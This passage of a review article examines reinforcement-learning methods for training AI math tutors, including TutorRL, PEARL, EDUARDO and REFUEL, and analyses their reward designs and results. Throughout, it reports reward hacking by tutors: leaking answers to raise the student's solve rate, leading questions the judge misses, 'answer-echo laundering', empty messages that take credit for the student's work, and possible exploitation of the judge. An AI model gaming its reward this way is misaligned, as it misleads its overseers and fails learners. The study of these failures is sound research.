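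The hard version with λ = 1 leaked the answer in 5.3% of dialogues, but the student gained only 12.6 points, barely more than with the untrained tutor. When the researchers removed the solve rate from its reward and kept only the judge's verdict, the gain fell to 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. Letting the hard-version tutor plan in hidden notes before each message raised the gain to 20.5 points, but the same change lowered the gain from 21.2 to 17.0 points in the ordinary version with λ = 1.5.

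### Training on stored dialogues instead

Generating new dialogues throughout training is slow and can be unstable, so Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. They had the untrained tutor hold eight dialogues on each of about 3,000 problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the tutor to imitate about 14,000 samples that the judge had accepted. For multi-turn DPO, they paired dialogues about the same problem, marked the higher-reward one as preferred, and applied the DPO formula to the tutor's messages in 36,000 such pairs.

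Neither method reduced leakage. The fine-tuned tutor leaked the answer in 36.0% of dialogues and raised the solve rate by 8.9 points, while the DPO tutor leaked it in 35.6% and raised the solve rate by 16.4 points. Live practice with λ = 1.25 raised the solve rate by nearly twice as much as DPO, with less than half the leakage.

One likely reason is the problem with fixed data described earlier, since the stored dialogues all come from the tutor as it was before training. But the comparison may also be unfair to multi-turn DPO. The researchers took its settings from a study of mathematical reasoning and trained for a single pass through the data. On MathTutorBench, a set of nine tests of tutoring skills, none of the DPO tutor's scores differed from the untrained model's by more than 0.02. This suggests that training barely changed the model, rather than teaching it the wrong behavior.

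The supervised fine-tuned model also did better on some of those tests than expected from the solve rates. In the benchmark's main test of scaffolding, its replies beat a human teacher's 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the λ = 1.25 tutor and 37% for the untrained model.

Google's two LearnLM models, which are much larger, rarely leaked the answer but helped the student little. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, for example, leaked it in 2.6% of dialogues and produced a gain of 1.5 points. The small TutorRL model roughly matched them on leakage and clearly beat them on the student's results. But both Google models scored higher than any version of TutorRL on the independent measure of teaching, with 6.8 for LearnLM 2.0 Flash and 5.9 for LearnLM 1.5 Pro.

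### Does the tutor forget mathematics?

Training a model to teach can make it worse at solving problems. The researchers checked for this using MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (harder mathematics).

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9% | 86.8% | 75.4% |
| TutorRL, hard version | 77.3% | 86.1% | 73.6% |
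| TutorRL, hard version with hidden notes | 77.1% | 85.3% | 76.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.3% | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 78.0% | 87.0% | 76.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's mathematics scores by 7 to 9 points, while reinforcement learning lowered them only a little. However, the paper gives these scores only for the hard version. On MathTutorBench's problem-solving test, accuracy fell from 87% to 79% with λ = 0.75 and to 83% with λ = 1.25. So the claim that this training preserves reasoning is well supported for the hard version but doubtful for the versions that taught better.

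A tutor can patiently guide a student to a wrong answer. In one test problem, someone means to press a calculator's x² key, presses √x by mistake and gets 9. The number entered must have been 81, so the right answer is 81², or 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the λ = 0.75 tutor's dialogue on this problem as an example of good guidance. The tutor asks short, clear questions, but then wrongly announces that the answer would have been 81 and congratulates the student on figuring it out. In their example of bad teaching, DeepSeek-V3 lectures the student at length but reaches the correct answer.

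### The answer stays in view

The student is tested on the problem it has just discussed, with the tutor's messages still in its prompt, so the easiest way to raise the solve rate, r_sol, is to put the answer, or most of it, in those messages. The penalty has to cancel that incentive, but it applies only to leakage the judge recognises. Tutors trained with weak penalties worked through most of the problem without stating the answer, asking questions such as "2+3=?" that left the student only the last sum.

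Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test on a different problem would measure learning better. Macina and colleagues partly do this by testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

Another response is to keep the test but replace the all-or-nothing penalty with a graded one. *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts hints into five levels, from an open question to a fully worked example of a similar problem. At each turn it estimates which level makes the student most likely to respond correctly, and rewards the tutor for giving one level less help than that. The penalty grows with the distance from this target in either direction. A second reward rises with the probability the student model assigns to a correct response.

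On TutorRL's 500 test problems, UCO's tutor raised the solve rate by 30.2 points and leaked the answer in 12.9% of dialogues, compared with 29.1 points and 15.1% for TutorRL with λ = 1.25. The difference in leakage is 2.2 percentage points, or 11 dialogues in 500, which could easily be chance. The UCO paper reports it as 14.6 percentage points, but 14.6% is the relative reduction. The teaching score improved more clearly, from 3.6 to 4.6. When Wei and colleagues trained tutors with each reward on the same 2,000 problems, the UCO tutor did better on all three measures, so the graded reward may well help. But it takes much more computation, since training UCO took 112 hours on eight H200 GPUs and needed Gemini 2.5 Pro to write candidate hints and answers at every turn.

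### When a reward has many parts

Good teaching involves more than solving the problem and not leaking the answer, but reward terms added to capture the rest can interfere with one another. In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a science tutor for Chinese primary-school children with rewards for raising the level of thinking and arousing curiosity. To reduce leakage, they also penalized the tutor for using key scientific terms before the child did, but leakage rose from 13.3% to 23.3% of dialogues. The share in which the simulated child reached the concept without leakage fell from 63.3% to 43.3%. The researchers suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words that made useful hints. The test had only 30 questions, so these are differences of three and six dialogues.

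*PEARL* is a more ambitious attempt. Its reward leaves out the student's solve rate after the dialogue, and a judge model instead scores the whole conversation on eight dimensions:

- whether the tutor's mathematics is correct;
- whether it avoids leaking the answer;
- whether it completes the lesson;
- how well it manages the student's mental load;
- how well it guides with questions;
- whether it prompts the student to reflect;
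- how well it adapts to the student;
- whether it is encouraging.

The judge also receives the reference solution and the simulated student's current knowledge. It can therefore count a direct explanation as leakage at the start of a lesson but as reasonable help after several failed attempts. If the tutor doesn't complete the lesson, all eight scores become zero, so it can't earn points just for being friendly.

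The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them and apply GRPO to the result. The dimension that varies most between dialogues then has the most influence, whether or not it matters most. Take four dialogues and just two dimensions, with invented scores:

| Dialogue | Avoids leakage | Prompts reflection | Advantage from the average score | Advantage when each score is normalised first |
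|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.73 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.21 | +1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.21 | −1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.73 | 0 |

The leakage scores differ by 0.8 and the reflection scores by 0.2, so with simple averaging, avoiding leakage would change a dialogue's advantage four times as much as prompting reflection would. *PEARL* instead subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation separately for each dimension before averaging, which gives both dimensions equal influence.

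*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason for doing it in this order. Suppose each dialogue can meet two requirements, and GRPO compares two dialogues by their totals. If one dialogue meets neither requirement, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Normalising each requirement separately makes the advantage twice as large for meeting both. This gave better results than ordinary GRPO in experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming. The paper also reports that a model may concentrate on an easy objective even when a harder one has more weight. It helped to give the easy reward only once the model had met the harder objective, which resembles *PEARL*'s rule about unfinished lessons.

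The drawback of separate normalising is that a small difference in reflection now counts as much as a large one in leakage. Dialogues A and D therefore end up with the same advantage, even though one withholds the answer and the other gives it away. In the extreme case, separate normalising would turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a full-sized advantage. *PEARL* reduces this problem by first rounding each score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so most tiny differences disappear.

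### Keeping the lesson short

A tutor that earns points for questions and reflection has a reason to keep talking. *PEARL* counters this with a penalty on length:

new score = ℓ + (rounded score − ℓ) × 0.98^(extra turns).

Here ℓ is the lower edge of the score's range, and the extra turns are those beyond the length of the shortest completed dialogue in the group. A dialogue that scores 0.9 has ℓ = 0.8, so ten extra turns lower its score to about 0.88. Its score can't fall below 0.8 however long the dialogue gets, so it always stays higher than that of a shorter dialogue that scored 0.7.

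That looks like a very mild penalty, but normalising comes afterwards. If two dialogues both score 0.9 and one is ten turns longer, their scores of 0.90 and 0.88 become advantages of +1 and −1. When a group's dialogues are equally good on most dimensions, length can decide nearly everything. This probably explains why the penalty had such a large effect when the researchers added *PEARL*'s components one at a time:

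| Training | Average score | Avoids leakage | Prompts reflection | Rounds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues only | 81.5 | 75.9 | 57.9 | 6.8 |
| + reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 74.1 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| + separate normalising | 91.0 | 84.7 | 92.4 | 16.4 |
| + rounding | 92.1 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 15.0 |
| + length penalty | 92.9 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the tutor got much better at prompting reflection but slightly worse at not leaking the answer. Normalising each dimension separately raised the score for avoiding leakage by more than 10 points without reducing reflection, which fits the argument about dominant dimensions. The length penalty cut the length of the dialogues by more than half, but the score for guiding with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6.

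The judge model that produced these scores also supplied the training reward, so a tutor could have learned to exploit its weaknesses. *PEARL* therefore also reports scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are lower overall but show a slightly larger improvement over the original Qwen model, from 69.1 to 84.2. The score for avoiding leakage rose from 41.1 to 76.5. The two judges aren't fully independent, because *PEARL*'s judge learned from 803,000 annotations written by Gemini 3 Pro.

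Experienced teachers then compared complete dialogues without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred *PEARL*'s tutor to the original Qwen model in 64% of comparisons and preferred the original in 31%. They preferred *PEARL*'s tutor less often than GPT-5.1 (38% to 52%) and Gemini 3 Flash (38% to 56%), two general-purpose models given only a prompt to teach by asking questions. The students in all of these dialogues were simulated, and none had to solve a problem alone afterwards.

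## Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

TutorRL needed a penalty because its test let the tutor raise the score by giving the answer away. Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, tried to fix the test instead of raising the penalty. Their method, EDUARDO, tests the student on a new problem and hides everything the tutor said.

Fixing the test was not enough, because a tutor may still give answers away even when it gains nothing by doing so. The method therefore tests the student on a new problem, lets it use only what it wrote itself, and penalizes the tutor for giving away the solution.

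### A new problem of the same kind

Macina and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each of TutorRL's Big-Math problems with new numbers or a new story, keeping the structure of the solution, so that memorising the original answer wouldn't help the student. In one original problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The quick way is to notice that m² − 2m = 7, so the answer is 8. In the new version, r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10. The same idea gives 14.

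Gemini then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the problem only if the two answers matched. The student, Llama 3.1 8B as in TutorRL, tried the original and the new version 16 times each. Its parameters are fixed and it isn't told to act confused, so its mistakes are not acted. The researchers rejected a new version if the student solved it in more than 75% of attempts, or if its solve rate differed from the original's by more than 37.5 percentage points. They also dropped pairs in which either solve rate was zero or above 90%. That left 8,671 pairs, 8,238 for training and 433 for testing. In the training set, the student solved an average of 28.9% of the originals and 28.0% of the new versions.

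These checks make it likely that the new problems have correct answers and are about as hard as the old ones, but they don't guarantee that the student has to reuse the method from the old ones. In one pair, the student has to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and then of 34,034. Since 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 and 34,034 is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, a student whose notes contain the first factorisation already has four of the five factors it needs for the second.

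### The student's own notes

Before the test, the researchers replace every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leave the student's messages in place. The student still receives a conversation in the usual format, so any drop in its score should come from losing the tutor's content rather than from an odd-looking prompt. The student then attempts the new problem 16 times.

Suppose the student turns 3(x − 4) = 18 into 3x − 4 = 18. If the tutor supplies the corrected line and the student replies "ok, x = 10", then once the tutor's words are hidden, the student's notes contain only a mistake and a bare answer, which are little help with 5(x − 2) = 20. If the tutor instead gets the student to try x = 5 in 3(x − 4) and 3x − 4, the notes include the mismatched results, 3 and 11, followed by 3x − 12 = 18 and x = 10. The student can follow these steps to solve the new equation.

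The idea comes from research on human learning, which has found that people remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read. But this test doesn't measure memory, because the student model takes it right after the lesson and can still see what it wrote. The Turkish students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had to put their notes away. A model that copies the layout of its own solution and changes the numbers does as well on this test as one that has understood the concept.

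A student can also repeat what the tutor said. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to say it back, which put the answer in the student's messages, where it stayed visible. They call this "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with no real content and got credit for whatever the student worked out alone.

### Two pass-or-fail checks

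To penalize the tutor for telling the student the answer, the researchers have a judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, read the problem, the correct answer and the dialogue as the student saw it. The judge votes three times on each of two checks, and the majority decides.

The first check fails any dialogue in which the tutor hands over the solution by stating the final answer before the student does, naming the key method before the student has attempted anything, or laying out every step except the arithmetic. A question also fails if it does the key step for the student, as in "what do you get when you factor out x?" This rule should catch many of the leading questions that weakly penalized TutorRL models asked. The tutor may still ask guiding questions, name a method after the student has tried something, or demonstrate it on a different example.

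The second check is mainly for correctness. It fails a dialogue if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, rejects a right one, or leaves a student's error uncorrected at the end. It also fails tutors that use either of the two tricks from development, which are asking the student to repeat supplied content and never engaging with the problem.

The "hard" version that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried also gave every rejected dialogue the same low reward, but it required all four verdicts to be favorable. If each verdict had a 5% chance of being wrong, that rule would wrongly reject about 19% of good dialogues. Requiring two majority votes, each based on three verdicts, would wrongly reject only about 1.4%.

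### From solve rates to a reward

The learning gain compares the student's solve rate on the new problem before any tutoring, p_pre, with its solve rate after the dialogue, p_post:

gain = (p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre) if p_post is higher than p_pre,

gain = p_post − p_pre otherwise.

If the solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.55 after the dialogue, the gain is 0.30/0.75 = 0.40, or 40% of the possible improvement. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the gain is −0.05.

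Physics education researchers have long used this ratio, called the normalized gain, because a class that starts with high marks has less room to improve. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined scores from 4,551 American college students and found that the measure favors groups that start with high scores. For example, a rise from 0.65 to 0.80 counts as 0.43, slightly more than a rise from 0.25 to 0.55, which is twice as large. This bias probably matters little in training, because EDUARDO compares dialogues about the same problem and scales all their positive gains by the same factor. It matters more in averages over many problems, where gains on easier problems count for more.

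The full reward is

- gain × efficiency, if the dialogue passes both checks and the gain is positive;
- gain, if it passes both checks and the gain is zero or negative;
- −0.2, if it fails either check.

Efficiency is at most 1, and it falls when the tutor's messages exceed 150 tokens or its hidden reasoning exceeds 512 tokens per message. A message of t tokens that exceeds its budget T gets a factor of

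1 / (1 + ((t − T)/T)²),

so a visible message of 300 tokens gets 0.5. The researchers average these factors over tokens, not messages. If a tutor sends one 300-token lecture and nine messages of 10 tokens, its visible messages get a factor of 0.62. A simple average over the ten messages would be 0.95, and the tutor could offset its lectures with filler. The visible and hidden factors are then multiplied together. In the example with a gain of 0.40, an efficiency of 0.9 would lower the reward to 0.36, and failing a check would lower it to −0.2.

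Even with 16 attempts, the estimate is noisy. If the student's true solve rate is 0.55, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.12, so the gain is off by about 0.17. Training averages out much of this noise, because each of about 100 steps uses 16 problems with 16 dialogues each. The training algorithm, DPPO, is a variant of GRPO that is more stable in long dialogues. A run takes 10–12 hours on eight GPUs, and the settings are the same for tutors with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

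### Removing one condition at a time

To find out what each condition contributes, Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor with one condition removed. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied none of the rewards, to judge leakage and teaching quality.

| Version of the 4B tutor | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage | Teaching score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 |
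| Without the two checks | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 |

The student gained almost exactly the same amount from all four tutors, although one leaked the solution about twice as often as the full recipe. On a separate benchmark, the full recipe's replies beat human teachers' replies 78% of the time, compared with 56–65% for the other three versions.

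The 13% figure is unreliable. In 27% of that tutor's messages, hidden reasoning used up the token limit, so the student received a blank message, which can't leak anything. In addition, 40% of the tutor's dialogues ran out of space before they finished. The ablation is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hiding the tutor's words.

Without the new problem, leakage rose even though both checks were still in place, probably because the student was tested on the tutored problem while it could see its own notes. The tutor could then earn reward by getting the answer into the student's messages, so the reward again worked against the checks.

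Each version was trained once, at one model size, and tested at one checkpoint. TutorRL's leakage moved by 8 points between neighbouring penalties for no obvious reason, so runs may differ by about that much through chance. The difference between 31% and 61% is probably too large to be chance, but chance could more easily explain the one between 31% and 47%. Macina and colleagues say that the experiment identifies which behaviour each condition affects but does not establish that all three are necessary.

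### Why a behaviour that costs nothing survives

The tutor trained without the checks gave answers away in most dialogues, even though this brought it no extra reward. This makes sense because training reinforces differences in reward. Suppose the tutor gives the answer in eight of its 16 dialogues about a problem and guides the student in the other eight, and the expected gain is 0.24 either way. Both kinds of dialogue have an average advantage of zero, so training doesn't discourage the tutor from giving the answer. With the checks, the reward is −0.2 for giving the answer and 0.24 for guiding, so the advantages become −1 and +1.

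The judge doesn't need to be very accurate. If it catches only half of the dialogues in which the tutor tells the student the answer, telling earns 0.02 on average, still much less than 0.24. Under TutorRL's reward, an answer the judge missed could earn nearly the maximum. In EDUARDO, telling and guiding lead to similar gains, so the judge only has to reject telling more often than it rejects guiding. This is probably why one fixed penalty worked at every model size.

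The untrained 4B model leaked the solution in 17% of dialogues, but 70% of its messages were blank, so the experiment can't show how strongly the tutor tended to give away the solution before training. Qwen3-14B gives a clearer comparison, because its leakage fell from 98% before training to 32% after it. The high starting rate made training difficult. A group of 16 dialogues teaches the tutor nothing if they all fail, and at a 98% failure rate only about three in ten groups would contain at least one pass, assuming the dialogues were independent.

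The 27B model leaked in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. The trained 4B and 9B tutors still leaked in 31% and 25% of dialogues. So the recipe can reduce leakage in a model that leaks very often, but it didn't improve a model that already leaked fairly rarely.

### Why simulated gain ranks tutors poorly

Comparing tutors by learning gain has the same problem. The table shows results on 494 test problems, with 95% intervals for the gain.

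| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 (0.10–0.17) | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.19 (0.15–0.22) | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 (0.18–0.25) | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.22 (0.18–0.25) | 9% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.29 (0.25–0.32) | 9% |

Qwen3-14B gave away the solution in nearly every dialogue and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of twenty, but their students' gains are too close to tell apart. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, which stay in its notes whatever the tutor does. The untrained 4B model is a rough, accidental test of this, because most of its messages were blank and its student still gained 0.10.

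Testing the student on the tutored problem, also with the tutor's words hidden, separates the two tutors better. The gain is 0.41 with Gemini and 0.20 with Qwen3-14B. But this test may mostly measure whether the student wrote the answer down, since the 4B tutor trained without the checks reached a gain of 0.38 while leaking the answer in 61% of dialogues.

EDUARDO-27B's higher gain is good evidence that training improved what it was designed to improve. However, EDUARDO-27B had practised with this student and the other tutors had not, so it may have learned to fit the failings of one frozen model, a risk that Macina and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that language models lack a child's working memory, emotions and developmental misconceptions. No human learners took part, and all the problems were mathematical.

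### What the tutor learned to do

The reward gives no points for particular teaching moves, so a change in the tutor's moves suggests which ones led to higher reward during training. Macina and colleagues classified the moves using 13 categories from *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues. That project started with real online sessions between tutors and American schoolchildren. Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor should have given more support or asked more of the student. At those moments, a language model took over as the tutor for three messages, with another model playing the student.

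Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with the 27B model before and after training, using the same simple prompt.

| Share of the tutor's moves | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for an explanation or justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining, or solving the problem together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
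| Praise, check-ins and confirming answers | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The checks account for why the tutor explains less and supplies fewer answers, but they don't require it to ask for reasons. It could have switched to hints or analogies instead. In one dialogue, the student has to decide which of two sequences is arithmetic, one that adds 2 each time or one that doubles. The untrained model explains the difference and tells the student to check option B. The trained tutor asks what the key difference is, and the student states it. That statement remains in the student's notes at the test, which may be why training favored such questions.

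This is a promising change, because studies of human learners generally find that asking them to explain helps them learn, although there is less evidence that the benefit lasts or carries over to classrooms. The reward may not be the only cause of the change. The training prompt names no teaching moves, but it does tell the tutor that students remember best what they "put into their own words".

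Guiding questions increased even more, but they aren't always a sign of good teaching. Zhang and colleagues classify them as support because they can funnel a student toward an answer without requiring the student to give reasons. In another dialogue, a sequence starts with 2 and 6, and each term is triple the one before. The trained tutor asks for the second term, then the rule, then what to do with the 6, so the student does all the work but has very little to decide.

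### The problem after this one

After training, the tutor also stopped setting the student independent work, which fell to 0.0% of its moves. Each replay contains only three tutor messages, so the tutor might still step back during an hour-long lesson. But in Wood, Bruner and Ross's description of scaffolding, the tutor helps less as the child improves. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) warn in *The learner who does not learn* that students become dependent on support that never fades.

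Macina and colleagues explain the loss by the length of an episode. Independent work pays off over several problems, while their reward is final after one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continued help leads to a gain of 0.30 on the post-test. Stepping back leads to a gain of only 0.22, because some mistakes go uncorrected, but the practice adds 0.05 to the student's result on each later problem. Over n later problems, stepping back is worth

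0.22 + 0.05n,

compared with 0.30 for continued help, so it is the better choice if the student will solve at least two more problems. A reward based on one dialogue effectively sets n to zero. Stepping back then has a negative advantage, and training removes it however large the later benefit is.

A reward at the end of a dialogue therefore ignores the next dialogue, much as per-reply ratings ignore the rest of the current one.

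The length of the dialogues also fits this explanation. The trained 27B tutor averaged 9.5 messages per dialogue, up from 7.1 before training. It ended 53% of the dialogues itself, down from 82%, and the rest ran to the limit. The efficiency discount applies to long messages but not to additional ones, so the tutor isn't penalized for asking another question, and the answer may add something useful to the student's notes.

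Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz found a similar failure with an even shorter horizon. They had language models plan sequences of five learning activities, and scored each decision in a plan separately against a fixed description of the learner. After they fine-tuned a model to correct the weakest plans, the average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Because the description of the learner never changed, the highest-scoring plan was to repeat the best decision five times, and the fine-tuned model did that. The study involved no tutoring dialogues, so it is only indirect evidence about EDUARDO. But if every practice dialogue starts with the student in the same state, training likewise doesn't reward the tutor for teaching the fifth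 lesson differently from the first.

One remedy is to reward the tutor for results over several problems, but this requires a simulated student that can change. Llama can become dependent on help or get better at working alone only through the text in its context. Even a series of five problems might not reward the tutor for stepping back unless researchers built the benefits of doing so into the simulation. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) uses a longer horizon, with a reward that covers long-term retention and the probability that the learner stays engaged. It aims to make the tutor return to earlier material, which learners tend to forget without review.

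Checking whether such a tutor works is also hard. *RegulaTutor* (2026) presents a framework for long-term tutoring and reports improvements on the LongTutor benchmark. But LongTutor tests the tutor on separate snapshots of a learner's history and doesn't measure what real learners retain or how they progress over time.

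## Working out which replies earned the result

A single score for a dialogue also applies to every reply in it. Suppose a tutor holds four dialogues about 1/2 + 1/3, and they score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives the first two dialogues an advantage of +1 and the other two an advantage of −1. Every reply is given the same advantage as its dialogue.

In the first dialogue, the tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2, the student writes "idk", and the tutor repeats the question word for word. Only the next reply, which suggests cutting a bar into ten equal pieces, helps the student make progress. Training reinforces the pointless repetition as strongly as the suggestion that worked. If the third dialogue opens with the same good question but fails later because the tutor makes an arithmetic mistake, training discourages the question in that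 dialogue.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give every reply in a dialogue equal credit for the result, as do Macina and colleagues, and both tutors improved. Equal credit can work because it is roughly right on average, though noisy. Suppose repeating the question lowers the student's chance of success from 60% to 40%, and the tutor does it in half of its dialogues. Training then reinforces the repetition in 40% of the dialogues where it occurs and discourages it in the other 60%, so its average advantage is −0.2.

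Estimating a reply's average effect takes many dialogues. If a reply raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, about 200 dialogues with the reply and 200 without it are needed before the difference in success rates is twice its standard error. A language model seldom writes the same reply twice, so in practice it has to learn from replies that are only similar.

MTPO reduces this noise with a second network that predicts the result from the conversation so far. Other methods estimate each reply's contribution by playing out alternatives, measuring how the student changes, or comparing shorter stretches of dialogue. Researchers have tested several of them only outside tutoring.

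### Playing the alternatives to the end

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) train a model with REFUEL, a method that replays its conversations from a chosen point. The current model first holds a conversation with a simulated user. The researchers then pick one of the model's turns at random, have the model write a second reply there, and continue that version to the end. A reward model scores both conversations. Because the conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, the difference between their scores equals, on average, the difference in value between the two replies.

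Training then adjusts the model so that, as nearly as possible,

log [π_new(y)/π_old(y)] − log [π_new(y′)/π_old(y′)] = η × (r − r′),

where y and y′ are the two replies, r and r′ are the final scores, and η sets the size of the step. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 and η is 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the odds of writing y rather than y′ should rise by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. DPO would record only that y won. REFUEL also uses the margin, and because it minimises squared error, it settles on the average margin when similar branches end differently.

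Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B playing the user. GPT-4 then compared 500 of the trained model's conversations with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained model won at each turn. The middle row shows results for a model trained with the same kind of update, also on its own conversations, but only on the last reply.

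| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
| Trained on the last reply only | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |

Looking ahead added nearly 5 points at turns 3 and 4 but less than 1 point at turn 5, which makes sense because there are no later turns to plan for. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pattern is only suggestive. Gao and colleagues' small model averaged 57% over all five turns, compared with 61% for a much larger model, but it beat the larger model at turns 4 and 5, which is the result they emphasise.

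It also matters where the branches start. A second test, which fixed the user's questions in advance, compared REFUEL with a version that branched from recorded conversations instead of the model's own. On one dataset, REFUEL won 83% of comparisons with the original model and the other version won 79%. On the other dataset, REFUEL won 80% and the other version won 34%. Branching from old recordings can fail badly, which fits the earlier point about tutors trained on another tutor's conversations.

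REFUEL is guaranteed to do about as well as any policy whose conversations the model's own practice covers. The guarantee doesn't help a tutor that almost never follows up well, such as the weaker one in the tell-or-ask example.

### Looking only a little way ahead

To save computation, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates only the next few exchanges, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and scores the conversation up to that point. The score adds task success to a judge's rating of how interactive the conversation is, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text. The method ranks candidate replies at each turn by this score, then trains Llama 3.1 8B on the ranking with DPO or by live practice.

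On a document-writing task, models trained to look one, two or three exchanges ahead did better than models rewarded for the immediate reply. Looking further ahead generally helped, but Wu and colleagues chose two exchanges to limit computation. In tutoring, such a short window could bring back the bias of per-reply ratings, because after two exchanges a tutor that gives answers may have finished the problem, while one that asks questions may have only just found the student's misconception.

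They also tested the method on 200 hard mathematics problems, where the assistant solves the problem for the user and doesn't need to teach. The best version got 16.5% right, against 12.5% for the original model prompted to ask questions. The difference is eight problems, which could easily be chance.

The study with real users is more informative. Wu and colleagues had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM, and users finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted version, which one participant described as asking "the same questions over and over". Between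 turns 6 and 9, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of CollabLLM rose. Its users also had complaints, and one said it made them repeat information they had already given.

This is good evidence that habits learned with a simulated user can carry over to people. But the study measured satisfaction and speed, and the Turkish students misjudged their own learning, which is a reason not to treat either measure as a sign of learning. Students may also need the effort that a writer wants to avoid when finishing a document.

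### What rollouts cost

Playing every candidate reply out to the end of the dialogue quickly adds up to a lot of computation. Suppose a dialogue has six tutor replies, the tutor writes two candidates at each point, and researchers play each candidate out twice. They then need 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 extra dialogues. Most of these start partway through, but if they all end at the sixth reply, they still contain 60 tutor replies after the candidates, as many as ten full dialogues.

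The estimates are still imprecise. If each rollout is equally likely to pass or fail, the average of two outcomes has a standard error of √(0.25/2), or about 0.35, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.5. If one candidate leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%, two rollouts of each will rank them correctly 39% of the time, wrongly 24%, and as tied 37%. Reducing each candidate's standard error to 0.1 would take 25 rollouts per candidate, or 300 extra dialogues for this one lesson.

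REFUEL avoids most of the computation by branching once per dialogue and letting the noise average out over the whole dataset. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* learns from past rollouts instead of running new ones for every reply. It trains a model to predict a conversation's final result from a candidate reply, then uses the prediction as the reward in ordinary single-reply training. The paper proves that this approximately improves the policy over the whole conversation. The predictions average over many similar conversations, so they should be less noisy than two rollouts. But they are based on the tutor that produced the data, so researchers have to update them as the tutor changes.

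### Two candidates and two rollouts each

Multi-Horizon Preference Optimization (MHPO), the method Shi and colleagues used for their tutor, combines rollouts with a judge's score for each reply. They first fine-tuned the tutor on about 14,900 human replies from MathDial, and then on examples of right and wrong student answers so that it could recognise when the student had succeeded. The main training goes as follows:

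1. At a given point in a conversation, the tutor writes two candidate replies.
2. GPT-4o scores each candidate from 0 to 100. The instructions favour short, clear replies with guiding questions, and include the human teacher's reply for comparison.
3. The tutor and the simulated student play out each candidate twice. Each rollout stops when the student solves the problem or after 10 turns. The candidate's long-term score is minus the average number of turns.
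4. The researchers combine the two scores, and the better candidate becomes the preferred reply in a DPO pair.
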